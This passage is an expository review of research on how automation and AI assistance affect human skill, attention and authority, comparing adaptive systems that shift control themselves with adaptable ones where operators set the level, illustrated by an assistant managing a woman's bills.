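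That problem matters even more in Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In their experiment, 124 American adults solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object, which reduced the one point earned for a solved puzzle by 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in the other.

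In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group with expensive help. All the groups had become faster or more accurate since the start. The group with cheap help improved less than the group without AI, measured in correct objects per minute, but the difference was only weakly significant even by a lenient test.

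Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for AI help did worse afterwards than people who did not. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard probably asked more often, so the help may not have caused the difference. The researchers give the same caution about their finding that people who worked alone for more of the middle phase improved more. The randomised comparison shows only that cheap help slowed people down later, without making them less accurate.

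In all three experiments, people learned less than they might have. None of the researchers gave AI help for months to some people who already had a skill and then withdrew it. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, likewise conclude that early studies of AI use do not establish a lasting decline after the help is gone. The experiments on levels of automation can't settle this either, since most lasted hours or less and tested how people recovered from a failure, not what they had forgotten.

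Machine-learning researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. Their search probably understates how much research exists, because most of the studies described here come from medicine, economics and research on how people use computers.

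People may not notice that a skill is fading. Wu and colleagues found that people's results with AI help led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. Likewise, the woman cannot tell from a year of correctly paid bills whether she could still manage without the assistant.

### Skills nobody needs back

Few adults could now work out a square root with pencil and paper, but losing this skill to the calculator has caused none of the trouble that Bainbridge described. Calculators seldom give wrong answers, and if one breaks, people can use the one on their phone. They almost never need a square root so urgently that they can't wait to find another calculator.

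Bainbridge's argument concerns work that may come back to the person, so the calculator doesn't refute it. Whether a lost skill matters depends on how likely the work is to come back, how quickly the person would have to act and whether somebody else could step in. A pilot can't look for a replacement when the autopilot disconnects, but the woman has weeks or months to deal with a tax return and could hire an accountant.

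People may also need part of a skill to check the machine. Somebody who has forgotten long division loses little, as long as they still have enough sense of size to notice that a misplaced decimal point has turned a bill of 80 pounds into 800. Similarly, the pilots may well lose little by forgetting how to tune in a radio beacon. But the skill that had faded was keeping track of where the aircraft is and what comes next, which a crew also needs to notice that the flight computer is wrong.

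So the woman can probably forget how to fill in the form without much risk. Forgetting what counts as an expense is riskier, because she may be liable if the assistant claims something she isn't entitled to, and she would not recognise the mistake even after an hour with her bank statements. She might also mind losing a skill she was proud of, as some operators do, even if she never needs it again.

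Her plan to hire an accountant depends on accountants staying in practice. If they leave tax returns to the same kind of assistant, older accountants may lose the skill and younger ones may never learn it. One person can safely forget how to do something if enough other people still know how, but she can't easily tell from her own finances whether enough accountants still do.

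## Adaptive automation, where the system shifts control

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was regular manual control, but few pilots in the Casner study ever chose to switch everything off. An adaptive system can give people work without waiting for them to ask, so it looks like a good way to keep them alert and in practice. However, much of the early research on adaptive automation aimed instead to take work away from people who had too much.

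### Relieving people and re-engaging them

William Rouse, who proposed the idea in the 1970s, later set out criteria for what he called adaptive aiding. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) quotes his view that a machine should help more when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable. He thought the machine would probably have to start the change itself, since the person who needs help already has too much to do.

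The assistant might relieve the woman while she is moving house by taking over the few bills she still pays herself until she has unpacked. If she hasn't opened a statement since the spring, it might instead try to re-engage her by leaving April's bills for her to pay.

Relief works if the bills get paid during the busy weeks, but re-engagement works only if she later notices a wrong payment she would otherwise have missed, or can manage without the assistant when she has to. Only re-engagement is meant to keep her engaged with her finances, though relief may also help by giving her more time to look at them, as it may have done for the students in the coloured-box experiment.

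Researchers often treat relieving people and re-engaging them as one goal. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes that goal as keeping people within a band of "proper" workload, so the machine should do less in quiet periods because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. Prinzel and colleagues suggest that adaptive automation may be more useful for preventing underload, although designers have concentrated on overload.

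A system that tries to do both has to determine which problem the person has, and poor performance can be a sign of either. In the unmanned ground vehicle simulation, software took over target recognition when a participant spotted too few changes on a map. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, instead gave a monitoring task back to participants who had missed too many failures. Each response makes sense only if the designers have correctly guessed why people are missing things.

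### What can trigger a change

The simplest trigger is a critical event, such as an engine fire or a surge in air traffic. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that starts its defences when it detects anti-aircraft radar. This method requires no measurements of the pilot, and Prinzel suggests it may be the easiest with the technology of the time. But an event shows only what is happening around the person, and the same surge in traffic might overwhelm a tired controller but give a bored one something to do.

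A system can instead measure the person's performance against a set standard. This accounts for differences between people, but the system can react only after performance has dropped. It is also hard to apply to someone whose job is mostly watching, because people who work with automation often do too little for their performance to reveal much. Laboratory researchers know how many faults each participant has missed because they planted them, but nobody would know this in a real control room unless the system planted faults there too. One way around this is to measure performance on a side task, as Kaber, Prinzel and others did with air traffic controllers in 2002.

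A third possibility is a model that predicts when people are likely to do badly, so that the system can act before they do. The model can rely on elapsed time alone. Parasuraman and colleagues gave one group of participants a task back after forty minutes because they expected monitoring to be poor by then. More elaborate models compare operators' actions with a plan of what they should be doing. Feigh and colleagues describe a helicopter system that adjusted the cockpit using a model of the pilot's current, planned and completed tasks. A model of a typical operator will be wrong about someone who is still alert after forty minutes or who stopped paying attention after ten.

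Physiological triggers rely on signals such as brain waves, heart rhythm and pupil size. People produce these signals continuously without having to do anything, so they suit someone who is only watching. However, they may show that someone is alert without showing what has their attention. Feigh and colleagues recall that a decade before their review, researchers had to glue sensors to people's heads and keep adjusting how they interpreted each person's signals. Feigh and colleagues thought better sensors had made such systems more practical.

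Designers can combine these triggers. Feigh and colleagues describe a system that checks the operator's workload, their current tasks and the state of the machine before it takes over a less important task. Combining triggers might also help a system decide whether to take work from the operator or give it back. If an operator misses alarms and shows signs of strain, taking a task away seems sensible. If the operator seems drowsy instead, giving a task back might help, though waking them up might be better.

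### A brain-signal system, step by step

The engagement index that Bailey and colleagues used comes from a system that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome described in 1995. The version that Prinzel and colleagues tested in 2001 switched a tracking task, in which participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a cross. It worked like this:

1. Electrodes record the brain's electrical activity at four places on the scalp.
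2. A computer measures the power, or strength, of three kinds of wave: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta waves are typical of alert people doing demanding work, alpha waves of people who are awake but less alert, and theta waves of drowsy people.
3. The computer calculates the index as 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta). The factor of 20 changes the scale but not the decisions, because it also applies to the baseline.
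4. Every two seconds, it averages the index over the latest twenty seconds. It leaves out any stretch in which the signal is too strong for too long to be trustworthy.
5. It compares this average with the person's own baseline, which it recorded while the person sat quietly before the task.
6. If the average is below the baseline, the person does the tracking by hand. If it is above, the computer does it.

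In this invented example, a participant has a baseline of 10, and the computer is doing the tracking. In the latest two seconds, beta power is 4, alpha power is 9 and theta power is 7, so the index is 20 × 4 ÷ (9 + 7) = 5. The system acts on the average of this reading and the nine before it. Just before this reading arrived, the last ten were 12, 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9 and 8, which average 10.1. Each new reading replaces the oldest one.

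| Seconds | Newest reading | Average of the last ten | Who does the tracking next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10.1 | Computer |
| 2 | 5 | 9.4 | Participant |
| 4 | 7 | 8.9 | Participant |
| 6 | 12 | 9.0 | Participant |
| 8 | 15 | 9.4 | Participant |
| 10 | 15 | 9.9 | Participant |
| 12 | 15 | 10.4 | Computer |

The participant's readings had been below the baseline for ten seconds before the system gave the tracking task back to them. The readings rose above the baseline again at six seconds, but the computer didn't take over until twelve. Averaging the readings stops one odd reading from causing a switch, but it delays switches in both directions.

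This rule uses negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. When the index falls, the person gets something to do, which should push it back up. Prinzel and colleagues also tested positive feedback, in which the computer took over the tracking when the index fell, leaving an inattentive person with even less to do.

An earlier version of the system had no baseline and reacted to whether the index was rising or falling. It could therefore take over the tracking task when a person's alertness had risen slightly but was still far below normal and they needed to be re-engaged.

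Prinzel and colleagues randomly divided 36 students into three groups of twelve. All did the tracking task while counting high tones among low ones. In the adaptive group, the system responded to each student's brain signals. Each student in the yoked group got the same switches as a partner in the adaptive group, regardless of their own brain signals. The control group got a similar number of switches at random times.

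Students in the adaptive group made the smallest tracking errors and counted the tones most accurately when the system used negative feedback. They also rated their workload much lower than the other students did. The yoked students had the same switches, so neither the number of switches nor the amount of manual work can explain the advantage. Matching the switches to the student's state at the time seems to have mattered.

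The experiment still provides little evidence about the kind of engagement plant owners worry about. The automation never failed, so nobody had to notice a fault or take over unexpectedly. Each trial lasted only sixteen minutes, and under negative feedback the system switched about 69 times, or once every fourteen seconds. Few real jobs could pass between person and machine that often. The baseline is also a questionable target, since the average alertness of somebody sitting quietly isn't necessarily right for flying an aircraft. And the system relieved students about half the time, so the lower workload may be due as much to relief as to re-engagement.

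### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman and colleagues tested re-engagement more directly, by measuring whether people noticed when the automation failed. In three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the engines. The computer sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

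In the middle of the second session, one group got engine monitoring back for ten minutes, and then the computer resumed it. A second group got it back only if they had been doing badly until then. The computer did the monitoring throughout for the control group. All three groups were poor at detecting failures during the first forty minutes. Afterwards, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the control group.

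*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, includes earlier accounts by the same researchers, apparently of the same experiment. The eighteen participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35 percent of the failures in the first forty minutes. In the ten minutes after the manual period, the groups that had done the monitoring themselves caught about 60 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent for the control group.

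The advantage shrank over the remaining half hour or so. In a further experiment, participants got the task back twice, and the second manual spell helped keep failure detection up. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual spell, although they caught more failures to begin with. These results support Bainbridge's remedy and suggest that the manual spells would need to come fairly often.

The participants had two tasks to do by hand during the experiment, so "underloaded" is a misleading description of them. An earlier study by the same group had found that people were especially likely to miss automation failures when they had other manual work. The participants had lost touch with one task while they were busy with others, and the remedy was to give them more to do for ten minutes. A system that measured only their total workload might have flagged them as needing relief.

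The experiment is less informative about which trigger works best. Both versions produced similar gains. People in the group with a performance test got the task back if they had caught fewer than 57 percent of the failures. The average was about 35 percent, so most of them presumably failed the test, and the two groups probably had nearly the same experience.

It is also unclear why the manual spell helped. Participants may have started paying attention again, or they may have been reminded what a malfunction looks like. The ten minutes also gave them practice at spotting malfunctions, but the experiment did not test whether they became better at fixing them. Some of the gain might have come from a change of routine, since no group spent those ten minutes resting or doing a different task. The reason matters little to a designer who only wants operators to catch more failures, but it matters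 more for predicting whether returning one task would help with another.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, treat intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, and adaptive automation as a way to manage their workload. Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, seems to report the same experiment. Thirty people ran a control simulation while watching a gauge. The computer took part for anywhere from none to all of the time, at one of five levels ranging from carrying out a queue of the person's choices to full automation.

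The share of time the automation was on had little effect on performance in the simulation or on situation awareness, compared with the level of automation. It had more effect on how hard people found the work and how well they watched the gauge, while the level made little difference to either. According to Feigh and colleagues, no single combination of level and time was best for every purpose.

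If people's awareness barely depends on how much of the time they work by hand, returning the whole task now and then may do little to improve it. It may be better to leave people a part in the task while the automation is on. The engine experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured whether people caught failures, not how well they understood the situation. Kaber and Endsley varied how long the automation was on, and their results are a reason to doubt that manual time alone keeps people aware. They didn't test returning the task when a particular person needed it.

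### What switching costs

Any change of control can leave people unsure who is doing what, which researchers call mode confusion. The Strasbourg crash may have involved it, although the crew had set the automation themselves. An adaptive system can change without anyone touching it, so people can't rely on remembering their last instruction. Prinzel warns that automation that acts on its own authority and gives no feedback leaves operators asking what it is doing.

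The clearest evidence of harm comes from conventional automation. Feigh and colleagues mention aviation accidents in which the autopilot disengaged when the crew did not expect it. Operators need to know when an adaptation will end as well as when it has started, but Feigh and colleagues point out that researchers have studied when one should start more than how long it should last or when it should stop.

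Warnings before a switch may help, and the researchers gave them in the engine experiment. Morrison reports that Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez compared cockpit displays and found that returning to manual control disrupted people less when they could act directly on the objects on the screen.

People also need effort to take over a task from a computer, because they have to stop what they were doing, find out the task's current state and get back into its rhythm. Prinzel and colleagues describe a study by Hadley and others in which nine people alternated with a computer on a tracking task, switching every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They tracked most accurately with 15-second cycles but found those the most work. In the seconds after each switch, their brains also responded more weakly and slowly to the tones they were listening for than with longer cycles. Hadley and colleagues concluded that people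 did better only by working harder.

Longer periods between switches seem to do less harm. In an experiment that alternated ten-minute blocks, people returning to manual control performed no worse after the computer's help. But Hilburn and colleagues, also writing in the Navy collection, found in a preliminary analysis that performance fell as the number of switches rose, even though there were only three to ten in twenty minutes. Participants had chosen when many of those switches happened, and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often, so this result is a poor basis for setting a maximum number of switches.

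Badly timed switches are a bigger problem for re-engagement than for relief. Relieving people too late leaves them overworked for a little longer, but a system that re-engages people returns control when they seem inattentive, and it may misjudge the reason. The engagement index falls when someone is bored, but it also falls when someone is falling asleep, because theta waves increase. Returning the controls to a sleepy pilot may wake him, or it may leave the aircraft with someone unfit to fly it.

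The woman's assistant has even less information. If she stops opening her statements, she may have lost interest in her finances, or she may be in hospital. Leaving her the April bills could help in the first case and do harm in the second. Even a system that used physiological measurements and a model of the task, described by Feigh and colleagues, predicted whether people could be interrupted in a way that matched their own reports only 78 percent of the time. Some systems request confirmation before switching control, but that works poorly if the person isn't paying attention.

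Performance triggers might also make people feel judged. In the engine experiment, a participant who got the task back had in effect failed a test. An operator who knew the rule might take each returned task as a reprimand, or start reporting doubtful malfunctions to keep the score up. This is conjecture, and none of the experiments on performance triggers described here measured it. Prinzel and colleagues asked their students how hard the work was, but not whether they minded a computer assessing them. Students in a short experiment have little reason to care, but a pilot might worry that the airline would see the record.

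The most serious objection concerns authority. Prinzel quotes Billings and Woods's 1994 warning that adaptive automation was a "potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to be responsible for safety. Feigh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one party is responsible for the result while another controls how the work is done. For example, a pilot who must land safely might get a task back from the system when she would have kept it automated. She could switch the system off only if its designers allowed it and she noticed what it had done.

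## Adaptable automation, where the operator sets the level

Adaptable automation avoids the objection about authority because only the pilot changes the level, though it relies on her to notice when a change is needed and make it. Having that choice might keep her engaged, but only if she uses it.

### The case for letting people choose

People often know things that a system can't measure. The woman knows whether she has lost interest in her statements or is in hospital, but her assistant can't tell. She also knows that she is about to change jobs, so she could take back control of her budget for a few months before anything in her accounts looks unusual.

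She also makes every change herself, so she expects it, which makes mode confusion less likely. Confusion can still happen, since somebody who changes a payment rule in January may not remember it in June. The person responsible for the result also decides how much to hand over to the automation.

Control over the level may also affect how people feel about their work. Some air traffic controllers use software that proposes a landing order for aircraft, which controllers used to work out themselves. The researcher Michèle Rieth says in Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence once automation moves from supplying information to making decisions.

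### Calling a play

Choosing one level for a whole job is crude, but setting a level for every small part could take longer than doing the work. Delegation interfaces try to avoid both problems. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), modelled them on how people hand work to other people. A conference organiser might give an experienced colleague only a date and a budget, but tell a new one which caterer to ring and what to order.

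Miller and Parasuraman treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks. The person and the machine need to share a model of how the job breaks down into smaller tasks so that the person can hand over one part and keep another. Miller and Parasuraman borrowed the idea of a playbook from sports teams, where a coach calls a play by name and players who have learned it work out the details on the field.

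Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to give such instructions. The table paraphrases them and applies each to the woman's finances.

| What the person gives | Example | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Have 3,000 pounds in savings by June" | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Pay the rent, then the bills, then save the rest" | Follow the plan whatever the result, or report that it can't |
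| Something to avoid | "Never let my account go overdrawn" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | "Pay the roofer out of savings" | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | "Paying on time matters more than earning interest" | Look for the best result by those priorities |

Miller also describes a prototype playbook for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, which he and his colleagues developed with Honeywell Laboratories. It works like this:

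1. The operator chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield.
2. The planning software already has a model of that play. The aircraft have to fly in, attack and fly out, and they may also have to suppress air defences.
3. The operator marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.
4. She can now press "Finish Plan", and the software chooses the aircraft and works out the rest.
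5. If she wants more say, she opens up part of the play first. She can decide whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, limit their altitude at take-off, or go on until she has specified the smallest actions they can perform.
6. The software checks the plan and reports any problem that makes it impossible, such as a target too far away for the fuel on board.

An operator can make a complete plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the play and the four places. The same screen therefore suits an operator who has a minute or an hour. But someone who always presses "Finish Plan" after five selections chooses the mission without necessarily knowing how the aircraft will carry it out.

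The prototype supported planning before take-off and accepted only plans and things to include. Miller and others also built a delegation interface for RoboFlag, a game played by teams of robots. An experiment provided initial evidence that this kind of interface helps one person supervise several robots.

Delegation also makes demands on the person. In Miller's account, supervisors have to know what their subordinates can and can't do, and give more explicit instructions when they have doubts. A person who has stopped following the work may have no doubts, and so may see no reason to give more explicit instructions.

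### How often people switch

In one experiment, forty people learned to run a simulated industrial process, choosing among six levels of automation. They trained for three hours with automation that was either 100 or 50 percent reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable.

Most of the forty participants seldom switched levels, and most settled on one that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. Preferences still varied a lot between participants, which the researchers saw as a reason to favour adaptable automation, since no fixed level would have suited everybody.

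The researchers found that having a choice didn't prevent complacency when the automation was fully reliable. A system that never fails needs little checking, but the participants couldn't know that this one wouldn't fail.

An option may matter to people even if they rarely use it. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and with 126 air traffic controllers. All participants had to do two tasks at once. Some had automation that supplied information, some had automation that made decisions, and others could switch between the two.

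The participants who could switch rarely did. Even so, the results in both groups suggested that adaptable automation could increase people's sense of autonomy. It also led to high satisfaction and a better view of their own role, without hurting performance or adding to workload. Since people switched so little, most of the benefit probably came from having the option. That option might lose its appeal after a year in a real control room if nobody used it.

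Feeling autonomous is also different from having authority. People might feel in charge of controls that do nothing until they test them. The switch that Rieth and colleagues provided worked, so participants had authority over the level of automation whether or not they used it. But their satisfaction doesn't show that they followed the tasks more closely or could have managed without help.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

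*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarises John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 finding that people often forgo automation when they are more confident in their own ability to do a task than in the machine's.

Suppose a pump controller works equally well for two operators, and both rate their trust in it at 6 out of 10. One leaves it on automatic because she rates her confidence in controlling the pump by hand at 4, while the other switches it off because he rates his at 8.

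*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Lee tracked how much they used the controllers and how they rated their trust and self-confidence. A model based on those ratings and each person's own bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in use. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but some of it may just reflect people carrying on as before, because Lee used a time series model, which typically predicts later values partly from earlier ones.

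A single fault also affected trust over several trials. In the last experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they did not trust it, so some distrust may help keep people attentive.

This might explain why some operators cling to manual control in the studies that Bailey and colleagues cite, while most of the forty participants handed over most of their tasks. Experienced operators may have more confidence in themselves than people who learned a simulation that morning. *Understanding is key*, an observational study of experienced rail signallers, found clear differences in what they did even in very similar circumstances. Laboratory studies had consistently found that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but the strongest factor in the signallers' trust was how well they understood it.

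Lee and Moray's comparison depends on people's beliefs about the machine and themselves, which can be wrong. The woman trusts her assistant a great deal after five hundred correct payments, and she presumably has little confidence that she could do her own tax return after years without practice. Both are reasons to leave the assistant in charge, and both grow stronger the longer she does so. If she is like the people Wu and colleagues studied, who overestimated how well they would do without AI, she might take the work back sooner, but only because she overrates her ability.

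### Choosing badly

In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018), students had to pick out short lines on a screen and short tones in their headphones from slightly longer ones. A computer that was right 90 percent of the time could help them. In the first experiment, 36 students chose among four levels of help and could switch whenever they liked. In the second, 32 other students could not choose the level. Half answered first and could revise after seeing the computer's answer. For the other half, the computer answered and the student had three seconds to veto.

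The students who couldn't choose the level of automation generally did better. Thropp and colleagues suggest that managing the levels took effort, that students may not have noticed when they needed more help, or that they preferred a way of working that wasn't the most effective. They conclude that how much control operators want "does not necessarily reflect their actual needs".

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Thropp and colleagues compared two separate experiments. Only the students who could choose were able to work without any help, and time spent that way probably lowered their scores. People also seem to know something about their own needs. When Thropp and colleagues asked a larger group about a hypothetical task, students with poor attention control wanted the computer to do 67.5 percent of it on average, compared with 61.5 percent among students with good attention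 control.

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when something breaks, which neither earlier experiment did. They ran the study at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Sixteen employees, four of whom had experience running industrial processes, operated a simulated chemical plant that mixed products for two customers. They had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and temperature, within set ranges. Before starting the experiment, each participant had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.

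Each participant then worked with four versions of the plant over four days:

- In the manual version, they controlled every pump and valve.
- In the intermediate version, the computer proposed a correction when a quantity began to drift, and carried it out if the participant confirmed.
- In the adaptable version, participants could hand over any of four sections of the plant, as long as they also handed over every section that fed into it.
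- In the automatic version, the computer ran everything, though participants could take over individual pumps and valves.

Occasionally a customer changed an order, or a pump failed or slowed down. The table gives average results for the minute after production resumed with the new order and for the minute after a pump fault.

| Version | Seconds out of range after a new order | Seconds out of range after a fault | Safety shutdowns after a fault |
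|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Adaptable automation performed almost as well as full automation while everything worked. After a fault, the plant stayed out of range for about twice as long with adaptable automation as it did under manual control. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that letting people choose the level would avoid the usual trade-off, in which more automation helps until it fails. They concluded that adaptable automation had fulfilled only half its promise. In an earlier experiment with 101 students, they had found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate versions.

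These are averages for sixteen people who varied widely. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst averaged 35. Le Blanc and colleagues don't report significance tests for the differences or break the results down by how much each participant delegated. Someone who handed over all four sections was in much the same position as in the automatic version. The design may have encouraged people to hand over all four, because anyone who wanted help with a mixing tank had to automate everything upstream as well.

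The comparison with the intermediate version is not quite fair either. Its proposals probably drew participants' attention to quantities that were drifting after a fault, so they may have recovered faster because of these warnings rather than because they had been more involved.

Participants answered almost all of the situation awareness questions correctly in every version, so their answers revealed little. But they rated the adaptable version as the most stable and least complex, and said it left them the most spare mental capacity. How much people like a system is therefore a poor guide to how they will cope when it fails.

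### Choosing how much the system explains

People could also choose how much information the machine gives about a decision it proposes. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Participants had to pick the best unmanned vehicle for each mission, and a computer recommended one, sometimes wrongly. The computer gave less information about its recommendation in some conditions and more in others, and in the rest participants chose between the two.

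Participants who could choose asked for the fuller information on 41 percent of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult. The risk of the decision did not affect how often they asked. The woman might likewise ask her assistant to explain a confusing letter from the tax office, but not a large transfer that looks simple.

Letting people choose whether to see fuller information did not help them judge when to follow the advice. Showing it every time made them faster but did not improve their judgement either, so the choice was unlikely to help. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled this work with their earlier experiments, fuller information did improve accuracy, so the choice may be worth testing again in a task where the information clearly helps.

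Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an automated system usually can't save people mental work if they have to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what the person has delegated should determine what the system reports. If the woman told her assistant to pay the roofer out of savings, it should tell her when it can't, but it needn't explain every routine payment.

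### A level nobody changes

Most people in these experiments seldom switched levels, so the level in adaptable automation may normally stay the same. How engaged operators are depends partly on why they don't change it.

Suppose a woman and her neighbour both have assistants that pay any bill under 200 pounds without asking. The neighbour set that limit after going through a year of bills. When energy prices rose, she considered lowering it and decided not to. The woman's assistant came with the same limit, and she has never opened the settings page. Both systems are adaptable and behave identically, but only the neighbour has decided how much to delegate.

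Leaving a setting alone can be an exercise of authority if the person would have changed it given a good reason. For that, she has to know that the setting exists, what it does and roughly what has been happening to her bills. A captain who leaves the autopilot on for a whole flight normally knows the equivalent facts about the flight and can switch the autopilot off in a second. The woman also has the right to change her setting, but she would not know when to do it.

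The main weakness of adaptable automation as a way to keep people engaged is that it depends on the person noticing when the level should change, and people at high levels of automation are the most likely to miss this. For example, a woman who has lost track of her finances because of a high automation setting may be quite content with that setting.

With an adaptable system, people keep authority over the level of automation, at least formally. They keep authority over the decisions themselves only if they choose a level that leaves those decisions to them, as most of the forty participants did. If the woman tells her assistant to pay everything and report nothing, she has given up the individual decisions, though she can choose to make them herself again.

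Letting operators set the level doesn't ensure that they pay attention, judging by the complacency among the forty participants and the slow recoveries in Idaho. An operator may pay closer attention because she chose to keep part of the work, but it is the work that then holds her attention, and a designer could have assigned it to her.

Competence depends on whether people choose to practise, and few of the pilots in the Casner study ever practised with all the automation switched off. The Idaho participants each spent about ten hours on the experiment, long enough to learn a simulated plant but far too short to show whether people who set their own level of automation would practise often enough to keep a skill for years.

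## Experiments that compare the two designs

An adaptive system can misjudge why someone has stopped paying attention, and a person who sets the level of automation herself may never notice that she should take work back. Few researchers have compared the two designs directly, and a fair comparison is hard to set up.

### Who made the switch and when it came

Suppose the woman's assistant hands the job of handling her bills back to her in April, while her sister decides to take back her own bills in June. By Christmas, the sister knows her accounts better than the woman knows hers. That may be because the sister chose to take the job back, or because June was a quieter month and she had time to learn what the bills were for.

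Comparing the sister with a yoked partner, like the ones in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, can distinguish between these explanations. The partner might be a cousin who gets her bills back on the same day in June without having asked.

Yoked comparisons, in which a partner gets the same switches at the same times as another person, are harder to interpret for adaptable systems than for adaptive ones. In an adaptive system neither person chooses the switches, so a difference between them shows whether it helps to match the switches to a person's own state. In an adaptable system the yoked partner loses both the choice and the good timing. If the person who chooses does better, either could be the reason. If she does worse, the burden of choosing must have outweighed the benefit of good timing.

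*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated unmanned aircraft. People did better when the level of automation in an image-checking task rose and fell with their performance than when it stayed fixed. However, any change in automation might make people more alert, whatever its timing.

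In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the automation based on performance for one group and at set times for another. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly in performance. But the performance-based group had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the test with yoked partners.

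### A brain signal against a button

Bailey and colleagues did use yoked partners, in two experiments with 36 students each. The students tracked a target, kept two fuel tanks at a set level and watched four gauges for faults that the computer had missed. The computer could take over only the tracking. In the first experiment, the engagement index determined when it took over. In the second, students pressed a button to have the computer track for ten seconds, the average length of its turns in the first. The table gives the average results.

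| | Adaptive | Yoked partners | Adaptable | Yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Missed faults that students caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Gauge readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload as students rated it | 59 | 63 | 73 | 61 |

In the first experiment, students with the adaptive system did not differ significantly from their partners on any of these measures. Matching the switches to the student's own brain signals helped in the study by Prinzel and colleagues but made no clear difference here.

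In the second experiment, students with the button managed the fuel significantly worse than their partners and found the work significantly harder. Most of them had the computer's help only about 7 percent of the time. The extra tracking by hand can't explain the difference, because their partners did just as much of it. Bailey and colleagues think the students with the button had the extra task of watching their own performance to decide when they needed help.

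The two designs were tested in separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to one or the other. But the yoked partners in the two experiments rated their workload about equally, at 63 and 61, which suggests that both groups found the tasks similarly hard. When Bailey and colleagues compared the designs directly, the only significant difference was in workload, which was 20 percent lower with the adaptive system.

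Students who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that pressing distracted them, but the students had been told to press when they felt their performance slipping, so poor tracking probably led to some of the pressing. The statistical test also seems to have treated each student's three trials as coming from three different students, which makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

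The evidence on awareness is more limited. After each trial the screen went blank and students reported the readings of five displays. This tests only perception, the first part of situation awareness. A questionnaire beforehand measured attitudes that make people prone to complacency. In the first experiment, complacency-prone students recalled about 55 percent of the readings and the others 73 percent. Most of that gap came from the yoked partners. With the adaptive system, students recalled about the same amount whether or not they were prone to complacency.

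An adaptive system might therefore protect the people who most need it, but only about nine complacency-prone students used one. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, the journal article on the study, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) report that students were more aware with the adaptive system than with the button. In their fuller account for NASA, awareness averaged 68 percent with the adaptive system and 64 percent with the button, and the difference was not significant. Individual students varied by about 25 points around those averages, so a four-point gap is weak evidence of any general advantage.

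### Noise, aircraft and practice

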